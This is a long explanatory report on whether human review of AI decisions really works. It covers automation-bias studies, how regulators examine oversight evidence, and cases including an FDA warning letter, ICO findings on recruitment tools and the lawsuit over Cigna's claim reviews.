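| Blind re-review | 20 of 400 AI recommendations were wrong (5%) |
| Seeded errors | Underwriters caught 42 of 60 (70%) |

If 5% of all the month's recommendations were wrong, there were about 600 errors. The underwriters made only 48 overrides, so they caught at most 8% of those errors, yet they caught 70% of the seeded errors.

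Chance can't explain the gap between the catch rates for seeded and real errors. With only 60 seeds, the 95% interval for the seeded catch rate is about 58% to 80%. The re-review covered only 400 cases, so its 95% interval for the model's error rate is also wide, at about 3.3% to 7.6%, or between 390 and 910 errors in the month. The underwriters caught at most 12% of the real errors if there were 390, and at most 5% if there were 910.

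If the 48 overrides were 70% of the month's errors, there were only about 69 errors that month, and a sample of 400 would contain two or three. The re-reviewers may have been too strict, but they would have to have misjudged about 18 of the 20 cases for the 70% figure to be right. The lender can check this in an afternoon by asking a senior underwriter to read the 20 files. It can also look up how many of the 20 the underwriters originally overrode, which should be about 14 if they caught 70% of errors.

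A more likely explanation is that the seeded errors were easier to spot than the real ones. Suppose 40 of the 60 were obvious, such as a monthly salary of £300 instead of £3,000, and 20 were subtle. The underwriters might have caught 38 of the obvious errors and only 4 of the subtle ones. Their overall catch rate would be 70%, but their rate for subtle errors would be 20%. If the model's real mistakes are mostly subtle, 20% is a much better estimate of the share that underwriters catch.

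The underwriters may also have recognised the seeds. Perhaps the copied applications had old dates, or a colleague mentioned that a test was running. An underwriter who suspects a test will read more carefully and will not be afraid to override the model, since no loan depends on it. This could explain why even the 20% for subtle seeds in the example is higher than the 8% for real cases.

The lender can distinguish between these explanations by disguising the 20 real errors and using them as seeds the next month. If the underwriters catch only two or three, the original seeds were probably too easy. If they catch 14 but still miss most errors in live cases, they are probably recognising the tests.

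In the meantime, the lender shouldn't tell an examiner that its underwriters catch 70% of mistakes. The best estimate for real cases is at most 8%, which means at least about 550 applicants received a wrong decision or a false reason. The lender also shouldn't assume the underwriters didn't try. If they opened the payslips in the 20 cases and still missed the errors, they may need training or a better screen. If they never opened them, the lender should ask whether they had time.

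### How often professionals follow wrong advice

A catch rate of 8% is low, but experiments have shown that wrong advice can seriously mislead trained professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and the least experienced radiologists' fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

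More recent trials have used language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The average diagnostic reasoning score was 84.9% with the unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The second group still received sound advice on three cases, so the loss on the other three was probably larger.

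The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology doctors with an AI that cited its sources. None of the AI's mistakes were planted. The doctors answered each question alone, then saw the AI's answer and sources and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 decisions (35%) where a doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, the doctor abandoned the right answer.

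When a doctor thought that none of the sources supported the AI's wrong answer, the doctor kept the right one in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support the AI, the doctor kept the right answer in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and a doctor who already found the AI's answer convincing may have judged its sources generously. Still, the result suggests that an underwriter at the lender could open and read a document and become more confident in a mistake.

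Other studies report smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology experts, put the rate of automation bias at about 7%, counting cases in which people accepted wrong advice that led them into an error. Part of the variation between studies comes from the choice of denominator. The 17 wrong switches in the dermatology study were 35% of the cases in which a doctor could have made one, but about 2% of all 736 decisions.

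*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The effect was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. The lender's underwriters might therefore show less automation bias than the participants in many experiments.

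On the other hand, mistakes are much more common in these experiments than at work. In the Pakistani trial, half of one group's recommendations were wrong, while the lender's model is wrong about 5% of the time. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews research on X-ray screening showing that people miss more targets, and clear empty images faster, when 2% of images contain a target than when 50% do. An underwriter who has just seen 30 correct recommendations in a row may likewise check faster and miss more errors.

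### Remedies that researchers have tested

Training doesn't seem to be enough by itself. All 44 doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and the flawed advice still misled them. The trial had no untrained group, so they might have done even worse without the course. A course of that length would take the lender's twelve underwriters 240 hours in total, enough time for 2,400 reviews. Practice on the model's actual mistakes might be a better use of some of that time.

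**Judging first** provides useful evidence, but its effect on accuracy is uncertain. The dermatology doctors all committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, but still abandoned many right answers. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed patients more accurately with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Judging first would at least let the lender count how often an underwriter abandons a right answer.

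Few experiments have directly tested **lower caseloads**, which seem an obvious remedy. *Stuck on Suggestions* did not find that time pressure made automation bias more frequent, but it may have had too few cases to detect a difference. Its results suggest that pressure may make the errors more severe. In the court study, law students without AI help had up to ten minutes a case and rejected 73% of the cases with the most serious defects. The court's attorneys, with four minutes a case, had rejected none of the six such cases in the sample. The students also had a checklist and recent training, so the extra time may not explain the difference. Giving the lender's underwriters ten minutes a case instead of six would require 17 of them at work each day instead of ten.

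**Changes to the screen** have the best evidence. In the court experiment, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, and a random half had the AI assistant. Those with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and caught most of its mistakes. The gains were largest where they had to search many pages for a specific fact. The assistant copied its quotations from the case file, so students could check them quickly. Quoting the file would work well for the van buyer's start date, which is either on the payslip or not. It would help less with a question of judgement, such as whether someone can afford a loan. A persuasive quotation could then mislead an underwriter as it did the dermatologists.

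Warnings can help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 doctors trained in AI, in which ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

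A traffic light might be less useful to the lender than in the trial, because the lender's model is wrong much less often. Suppose the light turned red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones. In the trial, where half the recommendations were wrong, about nine in ten red lights would have marked errors. At the lender, the light would turn red for 480 of the 600 errors but also for 1,140 correct recommendations, so only about three in ten red lights would mark errors, and underwriters might start to ignore them. The other 120 errors would have a green light, which could make underwriters even less likely to check them. The lender would also have to pay for 36,000 extra model ratings a month.

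Another option is to hide the AI's advice when the system is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from giving clinicians wrong advice but led them to miss more conditions (false negatives).

A change that takes far fewer resources is to make correcting the AI as easy as agreeing with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions from an AI and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort.

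The lender can test any of these changes before it pays for all of them. A re-review of 400 cases finds only about 20 errors, too few to compare two versions of the screen. Seeds based on past mistakes are more practical. The lender could plant 400 over two months, with half the underwriters using the new screen in the first month and the other half in the second, so that a few sharp underwriters don't skew the result. If they catch 40 of 200 with the old screen and 70 of 200 with the new one, the difference is very unlikely to be luck. Reviewing the seeds would take about 40 hours.

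## How regulators examine the evidence

The lender now knows that its underwriters miss most of the model's mistakes. An examiner starts with only a few documents and the right to ask for more, and cannot yet tell whether a month's 12,000 reviews were careful or hurried.

Examiners usually request documents, reconstruct a sample of cases, watch the system work, question the reviewers, compare all this with the firm's policy and write up the findings, in roughly that order. Regulators have done this in drug factories and brokerages for decades. They have much less experience examining how people check AI outputs, and in the EU the main duties don't apply yet.

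| Examiner | Established practice | Material on human review of AI | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Site inspections, with any observations listed on a Form 483 | General rules on records, signatures and audit trails, which also cover AI-assisted work | Routine for records, with little settled practice for AI |
| FINRA | Routine and targeted examinations of brokers | Suggestions about prompt logs, model versions and human review | AI is a theme of the 2026 examinations |
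| UK Information Commission (formerly the ICO) | Audits, by agreement or by compulsory notice | An audit toolkit with a page on human review | The toolkit is available, but newer guidance on automated decisions is still a draft |
| US state insurance regulators | Market conduct and financial examinations | A draft questionnaire on AI | Twelve states joined a pilot |
| EU market surveillance authorities | Inspections and tests of products | Legal powers in the AI Act and product law | No examinations yet under duties that begin in December 2027 |

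FDA investigators work from published manuals, so a firm can prepare from the same documents as its inspector. The main one, FDA's *Investigations Operations Manual 2026*, has a chapter on inspections. Separate compliance programmes for clinical research define the scope of an inspection, the interviews and the records that investigators request, according to the consultancy The FDA Group.

Brokers have less guidance, because FINRA's suggestions don't specify what evidence will be enough. In *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI*, GRC Report expects this year's examinations to concentrate on how firms manage AI in practice.

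### The document request

Suppose the van buyer complains, and an examiner writes to the lender on 1 December. The first letter might ask for:

- the oversight policy in force in June
- a list of the AI systems the lender uses
- a list of every refusal letter it sent in June
- the review records and logs for that month
- the underwriters' rota and training records

An export straight from the system, with its original dates, is more convincing than a spreadsheet prepared for the examination. The totals should agree, or the lender should explain at the outset why they don't.

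Records created after the examiner's request raise the most doubt. A review manual written on 2 December shows what the lender wants its underwriters to do now, not what they did in June. Reasons added to 40 old cases in one afternoon are no better as evidence of the original reviews. The lender may still write a timeline to help the examiner, as long as it dates the timeline honestly and cites the older records. The examiner can check the dates against file histories, backups and any hashes the lender sent to an outside party.

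Tampering with records can be worse for a firm than the original gap in them. In the UK, it is an offence to destroy or falsify information to keep it from the data protection regulator after a formal demand. Delay can also hurt a firm. Under US law, a drug counts as adulterated if its maker delays, denies or limits an inspection, or refuses to let the inspector in. *FDA Inspection delayed, denied or restricted for the Inspector* describes a 13-page draft FDA guidance that covers each of these in turn and would replace a 2014 version.

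### The insurance questionnaire

US insurance regulators, who coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), have drafted one of the most detailed document requests about AI. It gives state examiners a common set of questions. The NAIC first called it the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and later renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) explains that the old name had caused confusion because the document is not a certification, a rating system or a new law.

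Version 5.0, NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, has four parts:

- Exhibit A: how many AI systems and models the insurer uses, and for what
- Exhibit B: how the insurer governs them
- Exhibit C: details of its high-risk models, such as their versions, limitations and latest tests
- Exhibit D: the data behind the models

An examiner can begin with Exhibit A and stop there if the insurer's use of AI looks limited or low-risk. One question in Exhibit B covers human review. For systems that directly affect consumers, the insurer should discuss whether there is "a human in the loop", whether volumes are high, how it finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. The staffing question is a good one because an insurer that went from ten reviewers to four has probably changed how it reviews, even if its review policy stayed the same.

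None of the exhibits requests an individual review record, so a health insurer could answer every question without showing that a clinician had opened any patient's file. But the questionnaire only supplements ordinary examinations, and state examiners already have the power to request case files. The draft's introduction also says that insurers must show regulators that their oversight is "functioning effectively".

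The states began testing the questions in March 2026. NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) records that some used them in examinations they had already planned, and others sent them as a separate questionnaire. NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* summarises some practical changes made after feedback from the pilot. Insurers completing the checklist must now give the name and page of the document behind each answer. Examiners can then look up the passage instead of relying on the insurer's paraphrase, although most of the cited pages will still come from policy documents.

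NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026) lists insurers' complaints that earlier drafts of the tool were too broad, duplicated other requests and required details that insurers couldn't get from their vendors. But another comment asked for tests of the whole automated process as well as the model. This matters for human review because a model can pass every test even when the system that produces letters doesn't apply the reviewer's decision. In Exhibit C of version 5.0, regulators still ask about tests of the model's outputs.

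The regulators planned to consider a final version in November. The law firm Foley advises insurers to take even a pilot request seriously. Its *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* calls such a request "a de facto early exam-style inquiry" that may influence the scope of later examinations. Law firms have an interest in making requests sound serious, but under the draft itself, examiners would use the answers in planning their work.

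### Choosing the cases

The examiner should pick the cases. At a meeting of the NAIC's working group in August, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit-rating agency for insurers, suggested that a company should be able to show an example in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. This is a useful minimum, since a firm that can't find one example has a problem. But the lender could offer the van buyer's case, and an examiner who saw only that case would think too highly of underwriters who made 48 overrides in 12,000 reviews.

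Examiners can find problems quickly by targeting the cases that look risky, such as the shortest reviews, those that led to complaints, or those done in the last hour of a Friday. Suppose 400 of the month's reviews lasted less than a minute, and the examiner draws 20 of them at random. In five, the underwriter's reason contradicts the file. That suggests about 100 bad reviews among the 400, although the true number could be from about 35 to 195. The sample provides no estimate for the month's other 11,600 reviews.

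Examiners need a random sample from the whole month to estimate how often reviews fail overall. Software can check some things in every case, such as whether each letter went out after its review, so examiners should sample only for questions that a person has to judge.

### Sixty clean records

Suppose the examiner draws 60 cases at random and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is 4.9%. If the lender's reviews failed 5% of the time or more, fewer than one such sample in 20 would contain no failures, so the examiner can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 5%. When a sample contains no failures, dividing three by the number of cases gives approximately this upper limit.

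| Random cases, all without a failure | The true failure rate could still be as high as | In 12,000 letters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 11,400 |
| 12 | 22% | about 2,650 |
| 60 | 4.9% | about 580 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 120 |

Finding no failures in a sample of 60 is good evidence against widespread failure, but there could still be hundreds of failures a month. If the examiner finds one failure, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 7.7%.

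The result applies only to the population that the examiner sampled. An examiner who samples 60 review records from June can't learn anything from them about July, about letters with no review record, or about an applicant who asked for £9,000 and got £4,000.

The result also depends on what the examiner counts as a failure. All 60 records might pass a check for completeness alone. But if the model is wrong 5% of the time, those 60 cases would contain about three wrong recommendations, and judging by the lender's own tests, its underwriters would probably have missed all three. Finding them would take a blind re-review, which is practical for 60 cases but not for 12,000.

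### Rebuilding a case

Once the cases are chosen, the examiner tries to reconstruct each one, usually by following the record numbers back from the final letter. Insurance regulators also want to see change histories and to know whether a company can audit and explain an AI-generated outcome, according to PYMNTS.

A case is convincing if someone who has never worked in lending can follow it without help. Examiners begin to doubt it when an employee has to fill a gap from memory, with a sentence like "Smith would have checked the payslips at that point". A gap does less damage if it was recorded at the time. If a log is missing because a database crashed, and somebody wrote a dated note about it that week, the examiner has a reason to trust the other records.

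In a laboratory, FDA inspectors compare the final result with its audit trail and look for deleted results, unexplained changes, or a test that someone repeated until it passed. The FDA's 2018 guidance on data integrity advises firms to review an audit trail as often as they review the data it belongs to, which for a batch of medicine means before release. So an inspector can ask for both the audit trail and evidence that the firm reviewed it.

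The same habits would work at the lender. An examiner might look for decisions that changed after a complaint, one login active on two computers at once, or a payslip summary that an underwriter regenerated five times before approving it. Records can also look too good. If every review in a sample lasted between eight and ten minutes, the examiner should ask why no case was easy enough to finish sooner.

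### Watching the system work

Next, the examiner might ask to try the review screen in a copy of the live system. The examiner could submit an application and repeat the lender's own test of the hold by trying to send a refusal without a review. The examiner could also approve the loan against the model's advice to see how many clicks and which permissions this requires.

The demonstration is more convincing if the examiner supplies the application and an ordinary underwriter operates the screen, and much less convincing if a manager uses a special account with more authority than any underwriter has. A successful test in December is weak evidence of how the software worked in June, so the examiner should also ask for a list of software changes made since June. If the lender added the hold on letters in October, the van buyer's letter went out without one.

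Some regulators can examine evidence remotely. The FDA Group notes that the FDA's remote regulatory assessments may include interactive evaluations as well as requests for records. The FDA doesn't count these assessments as inspections, which the FDA Group says still confuses many firms.

EU authorities will have stronger formal powers. Under product law they can demand documents and data, inspect premises without warning, and obtain products under a false identity to test them. The AI Act lets them use some of these powers remotely. If an equality regulator finds that the documents aren't enough to show whether a high-risk system broke the law, it can ask the supervising authority to organise a technical test. Nobody yet knows how often authorities will use these powers on lenders, or whether a test of the system would include the underwriter who uses it.

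### Questioning the reviewers

Imsirovic told the insurance regulators that insurers asked about governance most consistently answer that a human is in the loop. Insurers mostly said this in conversation, and Imsirovic had seen little documentation. An examiner learns almost nothing by accepting that answer, so the useful interviews are with the people who do the reviews.

Smith, the reviewer, probably won't remember the van buyer's loan application after six months, and the examiner shouldn't hold that against the lender. The examiner will learn more by asking about the work itself, such as when Smith last disagreed with the model and what happened afterwards, how Smith would approve the loan in front of them, and what Smith does when they fall behind. Smith's manager shouldn't be present for the interview.

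Underwriters' answers become evidence when the examiner compares them with the logs. If an underwriter describes reading three months of payslips for each case, but the logs show two-minute reviews, either the account or the logs are wrong. An underwriter who admits to rushing on Friday afternoons, when the logs show the same, is more believable than one who claims never to hurry. If ten underwriters describe their work in the same words, they were probably coached.

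Regulators differ in their power to question people. FINRA can require a broker's staff to testify under oath. The UK's 2025 data act lets the Information Commission require people to attend an interview when it suspects a breach, but in a voluntary audit the Commission depends on cooperation.

### Comparing practice with the policy

By now the examiner has the lender's policy and a fair idea of what its underwriters do. The data protection toolkit from ICO is one of the few published lists for comparing the two. It puts its advice on human review under two headings, "ways to meet our expectations" and "options to consider". A firm may meet the expectations in some other way, and it can skip the options. (The page still refers to Article 22, which the UK has replaced, but the practical advice fits the new law too.)

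| Item in the toolkit | Heading | What an examiner could compare at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| A log of overrides, with reasons | Expectations | The 48 overrides with the letters that underwriters changed |
| A manageable caseload and enough time | Expectations | The number of underwriters who logged in each day with the 600 cases they finished |
| A written test plan, with the sample size and target accuracy | Expectations | The plan for the 400-case re-review with its results |
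| A way to re-review or overturn decisions, for example after one "rogue" reviewer | Expectations | Any reviewer with unusual results with what the lender did about it |
| Tests with deliberately misleading information | Options | The seeded errors with the underwriters' answers |

The caseload check needs only the number of cases and the number of reviewers. If the logs show that four underwriters finished all 600 cases on 16 June, an average of 150 each, they were rushing, and the lender can't use a better policy to excuse it.

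The toolkit advises firms to log human review decisions and the considerations behind the final decision, which would cover agreement with the AI as well as disagreement. It also describes a test in which the firm gives the reviewer misleading information "if the human disagrees with the AI". This seems to test whether reviewers can be talked out of a sound objection. A firm could reasonably also plant errors in the AI's output to test whether reviewers notice them.

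The examiner should also check how the lender acted on its own test results. Imsirovic told the insurance regulators that a monitoring dashboard that never changes anything is weak evidence. The lender's re-review found that 5% of the recommendations were wrong. The test is evidence of oversight if the lender then retrained the model or changed the screen. If it only filed the report, the examiner has proof that managers knew about some 600 errors a month and did nothing about them. A firm that claims human review but has never tested it leaves the examiner to do the test, though some firms may see the risk of such proof and conclude that not testing is safer.

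### Findings and follow-up

At the end of an inspection, the FDA may give the firm a Form 483, which lists "observations of objectionable conditions and practices", according to IPN's *FDA guidance (Dec 2025)*, a summary of guidance on clinical-research inspections. The form is not a final ruling. The FDA encourages a written response within 15 US business days, then classifies the inspection as no action, voluntary action or official action. *FDA Guidance May Move Goalposts For Form 483 Responses* (Nath, Akowuah and Humphries, 2026) reports that drug makers had no formal guidance on how to respond until the FDA issued a draft this year.

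The AI Act also has a limit of 15 working days, which applies when an authority orders a firm to correct, withdraw or recall a high-risk system that presents a risk and breaks the Act's requirements. A lender could write a good letter in three weeks, but it would struggle to hire and train six underwriters in that time, so it might have to stop using the model.

FINRA can close an examination without action, send a cautionary letter or refer the case to its enforcement staff. The Information Commission usually makes recommendations after an audit and later checks whether the firm has carried them out.

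Whatever form the examination takes, the quality of the lender's response matters. Suppose an examiner samples 60 of a lender's 12,000 cases and finds that in eight of them the underwriter never opened the payslips. "We have reminded staff of the policy" is a weak answer, because staff already knew the policy. A better response starts with a search of the logs for all 12,000 cases, which takes minutes. If the lender finds 1,540 reviews without payslips, it can have someone review those cases again, write to the applicants whose letters were wrong, and find out why the payslips went unopened, perhaps because they took 40 seconds to load.

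The follow-up should use cases from after the repair. Rechecking the original eight would show only that the lender had corrected them. If the examiner draws 60 new cases in March and finds that the underwriter opened the payslips in all of them, the failure rate has probably fallen from about 13% to below 5%.

### The proof drill

A firm can rehearse much of this before an examiner writes to it. In *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (The Regulatory Review), the technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas proposes a "proof drill", in which a team from several departments reconstructs one recent case by a deadline. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where organisations rehearse for attacks because written plans can hide weaknesses. He suggests a 72-hour deadline as a starting point for some kinds of work, not as a universal standard.

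Suppose the lender had run one in July. At 9 a.m. on Monday the 13th, an internal auditor draws one of June's refusal letters at random, and it is the van buyer's. The team has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to put together a file with Bouzoukas's four parts.

| Part of the file | What the team finds | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The application, the recommendation, Smith's review and edit, and the letter, all with times | None |
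| The system in force | Model 4.2, cut-offs version 7, and the risk committee's approval of the model in March | Nobody recorded who approved the new cut-offs |
| The inputs relied on | Fixed copies of the payslips and credit report, with matching hashes | Only one employee can open the archive, and it took a day to reach them |
| Accountability and learning | Smith's reasons, the manager responsible and June's monitoring report | Underwriters deleted "short time in current job" 11 times in June, and nobody told the team that maintains the model |

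The team finishes on Wednesday afternoon, and the auditor can follow the case from the application to the letter. The lender has passed on time but found three things to fix. It gives each one an owner and a date, then repeats the drill in September with a different case.

The team should record in a note dated 14 July that the approval is missing, and should not backdate an approval to March.

Bouzoukas thinks regulators could use the same exercise by requesting one case and seeing whether the firm can produce it without improvising. A failure would point to a weak control, which the firm should repair and test again, but it would not prove wrongdoing. This is one person's proposal, and no regulator seems to have adopted it under that name, although examiners already ask for individual files.

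Bouzoukas would apply the drill whenever a model's output changes the routing, priority or another consequential step compared with the ordinary process. At the lender, that would include a tool that decides which applications an underwriter sees first, even though it never recommends a decline.

One successful drill is very weak evidence about the other 11,999 cases. Even if 12 random drills in a year all succeeded, the failure rate could still be 22%. Drills are more useful for finding gaps that affect every case, like the archive that only one person can open. They also test only whether the team can retrieve the records, not the reviewer's judgement. If Smith had missed the mistake about the van buyer's job, the team could have produced an equally complete file in the same 72 hours.

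### Software that looks for gaps

Some of the reading could be automated. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested software that checks a firm's answers to an AI Act questionnaire for missing controls, using fixed rules and a language model. The test covered 41 questions about nine AI systems, in which two experts had identified 37 gaps. By the paper's reported scores, the software found 32 of them and raised eight false alarms. GPT-4o, given the same definitions and a few examples, found 24 and raised 29 false alarms.

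The software did best on questions with numerical answers. It caught every case in which a firm kept its logs for less than the Act's six-month minimum. It did worse at judging whether the people overseeing a system had the information and training they needed, partly because firms describe this in different ways. The sample is small, and the researchers did not measure how often the two experts agreed.

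The bigger limitation is that the software relies on what firms write about themselves. It flags words that suggest a control is missing, and words such as "partially" or "roadmap" that suggest a positive answer isn't quite true. A final step can remove a flag if another answer clearly confirms that the control exists. The lender could write, "An underwriter reviews every decline and has full authority to override the model." That answer would not trigger a flag, even if the lender had only four underwriters for a workload that needed ten.

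Driouich and colleagues describe their system as support for experts and warn that it could give false assurance. A firm could also run such a tool on its own draft answers and reword them until it stopped flagging them. An examiner could still use it to decide which of 200 answers to question first, particularly those with dates, retention periods and version numbers.

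## Cases in which the evidence of review failed

Several organisations have had to defend their claims of human review, or explain why there was none, to a regulator or a court. Some of these cases ended in findings, but the lawsuits against US health insurers are still ongoing, so the patients' claims about the insurers' doctors remain allegations.

| Case | Who is judging it | Position in December 2026 |
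|---|---|---|
| Purolea Cosmetics Lab | FDA | Findings in a warning letter; the firm has stopped production |
| UK recruitment | ICO | Findings about employers' general practice |
| Cigna | Federal court in California | Allegations; no ruling on whether the reviews were real |
| UnitedHealth | Federal court in Minnesota | Allegations; no ruling on whether software replaced doctors |
| Uber and Ola | Amsterdam Court of Appeal | Court rulings from 2023 |
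| Uber | Dutch data protection authority | A fine in August 2026, which Uber is appealing |

### Purolea Cosmetics Lab

FDA investigators inspected Purolea, a homeopathic drug maker in Livonia, Michigan, in October 2025. The firm told them it had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production or control records. In *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2026), sent on 2 April, FDA found that the firm had failed to review these documents for accuracy and compliance, which violated the rule that the quality unit must approve or reject them. Nothing in the letter suggests that Purolea claimed to have reviewed them.

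The investigators also found that Purolea had sold its drugs without process validation, the testing that shows a manufacturing process reliably makes what it should. According to the FDA's letter to the owner, the firm replied that it hadn't known about the requirement because its AI agent "never told you it was required".

A reviewer who read the AI's procedures line by line could find them all accurate and easily miss that a whole procedure was absent. To catch this kind of mistake, the review has to start from the regulations. A useful record would list each procedure the rules require, with the document that meets the requirement, the reviewer's name, the date and any corrections. At Purolea, such a record would have shown that no document met the requirement for process validation.

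The firm would have been in trouble even with a perfect record of that kind, because AI was a small part of its problems. The investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in the building. Purolea released products without testing them for microbes, and relied on its suppliers' certificates without checking that the suppliers' tests were reliable. Its quality unit didn't make sure that anyone reviewed the batch records before release. The FDA also classed the shingles and herpes products as unapproved new drugs. The case is weak evidence of how severely the FDA would treat a well-run drug maker whose only fault was one unreviewed AI draft. But the agency gave the AI problem its own heading and cited a rule that binds every US drug maker, so a better-run firm can't assume it would avoid a similar finding.

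Purolea has stopped making drugs. If it resumes and uses AI to help it follow the manufacturing rules, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". This includes advice, such as a chatbot's answer that a batch doesn't need a certain test, which the quality unit would have to clear before the firm acted on it. Purolea would therefore need to keep its AI conversations as well as the finished documents.

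The FDA didn't prescribe a form for the clearance. It required the firm to promise to notify the agency before restarting, and advised it to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation. The consultant may matter more than the clearance, because a quality unit that didn't know about process validation could sign every AI answer and still miss the same gap.

### Red, amber and green candidates

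In March 2026 the ICO reported on how more than 30 employers used automated recruitment tools. A typical tool scores how well a candidate fits the job based on written answers or skills tests, using weights the recruiter has set. Most of the employers called this decision support. They said that hiring managers looked at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and manually chose who advanced to the next stage.

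The evidence did not support this. Employers could not consistently show what they had done to stop managers from relying too much on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO also often saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. It concluded that, in practice, employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

The ICO gives the example of a manager who sees each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. The manager was trained to review every candidate, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of the reds as rubber-stamped, and therefore solely automated, even though a person clicked the button to reject them.

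Suppose 400 people apply, and the tool marks 40 green, 100 amber and 260 red. The manager spends five minutes on each green candidate, or more than three hours in all, and three seconds on each red candidate, or 13 minutes in all. The employer's system records a manager's name and a time for all 260 rejections. If an examiner asked for the files of everyone who got an interview, the reviews would look careful, because almost all of those files would be green. To find the three-second reviews, the examiner has to sample the rejected applicants.

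Decisions about candidates rated amber are the hardest to defend, because one candidate may have had a real review while another with the same score did not. The colour doesn't show who was reviewed, and only a record for each candidate could.

In the example, the tool's scores, rather than the manager's own judgement, decided how much attention each applicant got. Recruiters have always skimmed weak applications, and a quick look may be enough if half the answers are blank, but in those cases the recruiter has judged the application to be weak. The ICO contrasts the manager with a recruiter who goes through every candidate's score and answers, weighs them against other material such as CVs, and then decides, which it counts as meaningful human involvement.

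A log of which answers the manager opened, with a specific reason for each rejection, might have helped the employer. Evidence that some red candidates reached an interview because the manager disagreed with the tool might also have helped. The training record would not have. An employer that doesn't want to do this work can automate the rejections openly and apply the legal safeguards. Many employers may already be automating rejections. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% automated them entirely.

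### Cigna's batches

Cigna, a US health insurer, uses a system called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") to check claims for tests and treatments by comparing the procedure on the claim with the patient's diagnosis code. If Cigna's policy doesn't list that diagnosis as a reason for the procedure, the claim goes to a company doctor, called a medical director, who can sign off on the denial.

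In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the patients suing Cigna allege that its doctors signed these denials in batches, with no real review of any patient's claim. They rely on a 2023 article by the news organisation ProPublica and allege an average of 1.2 seconds per claim. Cigna replies in the same report that the figure is inaccurate and wouldn't prove the patients' case anyway. It describes PxDx as a way to approve covered care faster. It says the doctors considered the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim, and could rely on policies that already reflected the medical research.

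At 1.2 seconds each, a doctor would get through 3,000 claims an hour, but an average is a poor measure of work done in batches. A doctor who spent a full minute looking down a list of 50 similar claims would also average 1.2 seconds. The two sides disagree about what the review was supposed to be. A minute might be enough to check that two codes didn't match on each of 50 claims, but not to decide whether each patient needed the treatment.

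In March 2025 the judge dismissed the claim that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits. According to Cigna, the ruling was that the patients couldn't point to anything in their health plans that required it to pay or that prohibited a system like PxDx. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reported that the judge let claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition continue, given Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care. So even if Cigna was entitled to refuse every one of the patients' insurance claims, it could still lose if it had promised a kind of review that its doctors didn't carry out.

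The most useful record would show, for each claim, what was on the doctor's screen, for how long, and whether the doctor accepted the denial. It would be especially helpful to know how often doctors pulled a claim out of a batch and approved it, and how often PxDx was wrong. Successful appeals would not show that a doctor considered the claim before the first denial, though Cigna argues that its doctors can and would overturn a denial on appeal if they received evidence that the treatment was necessary.

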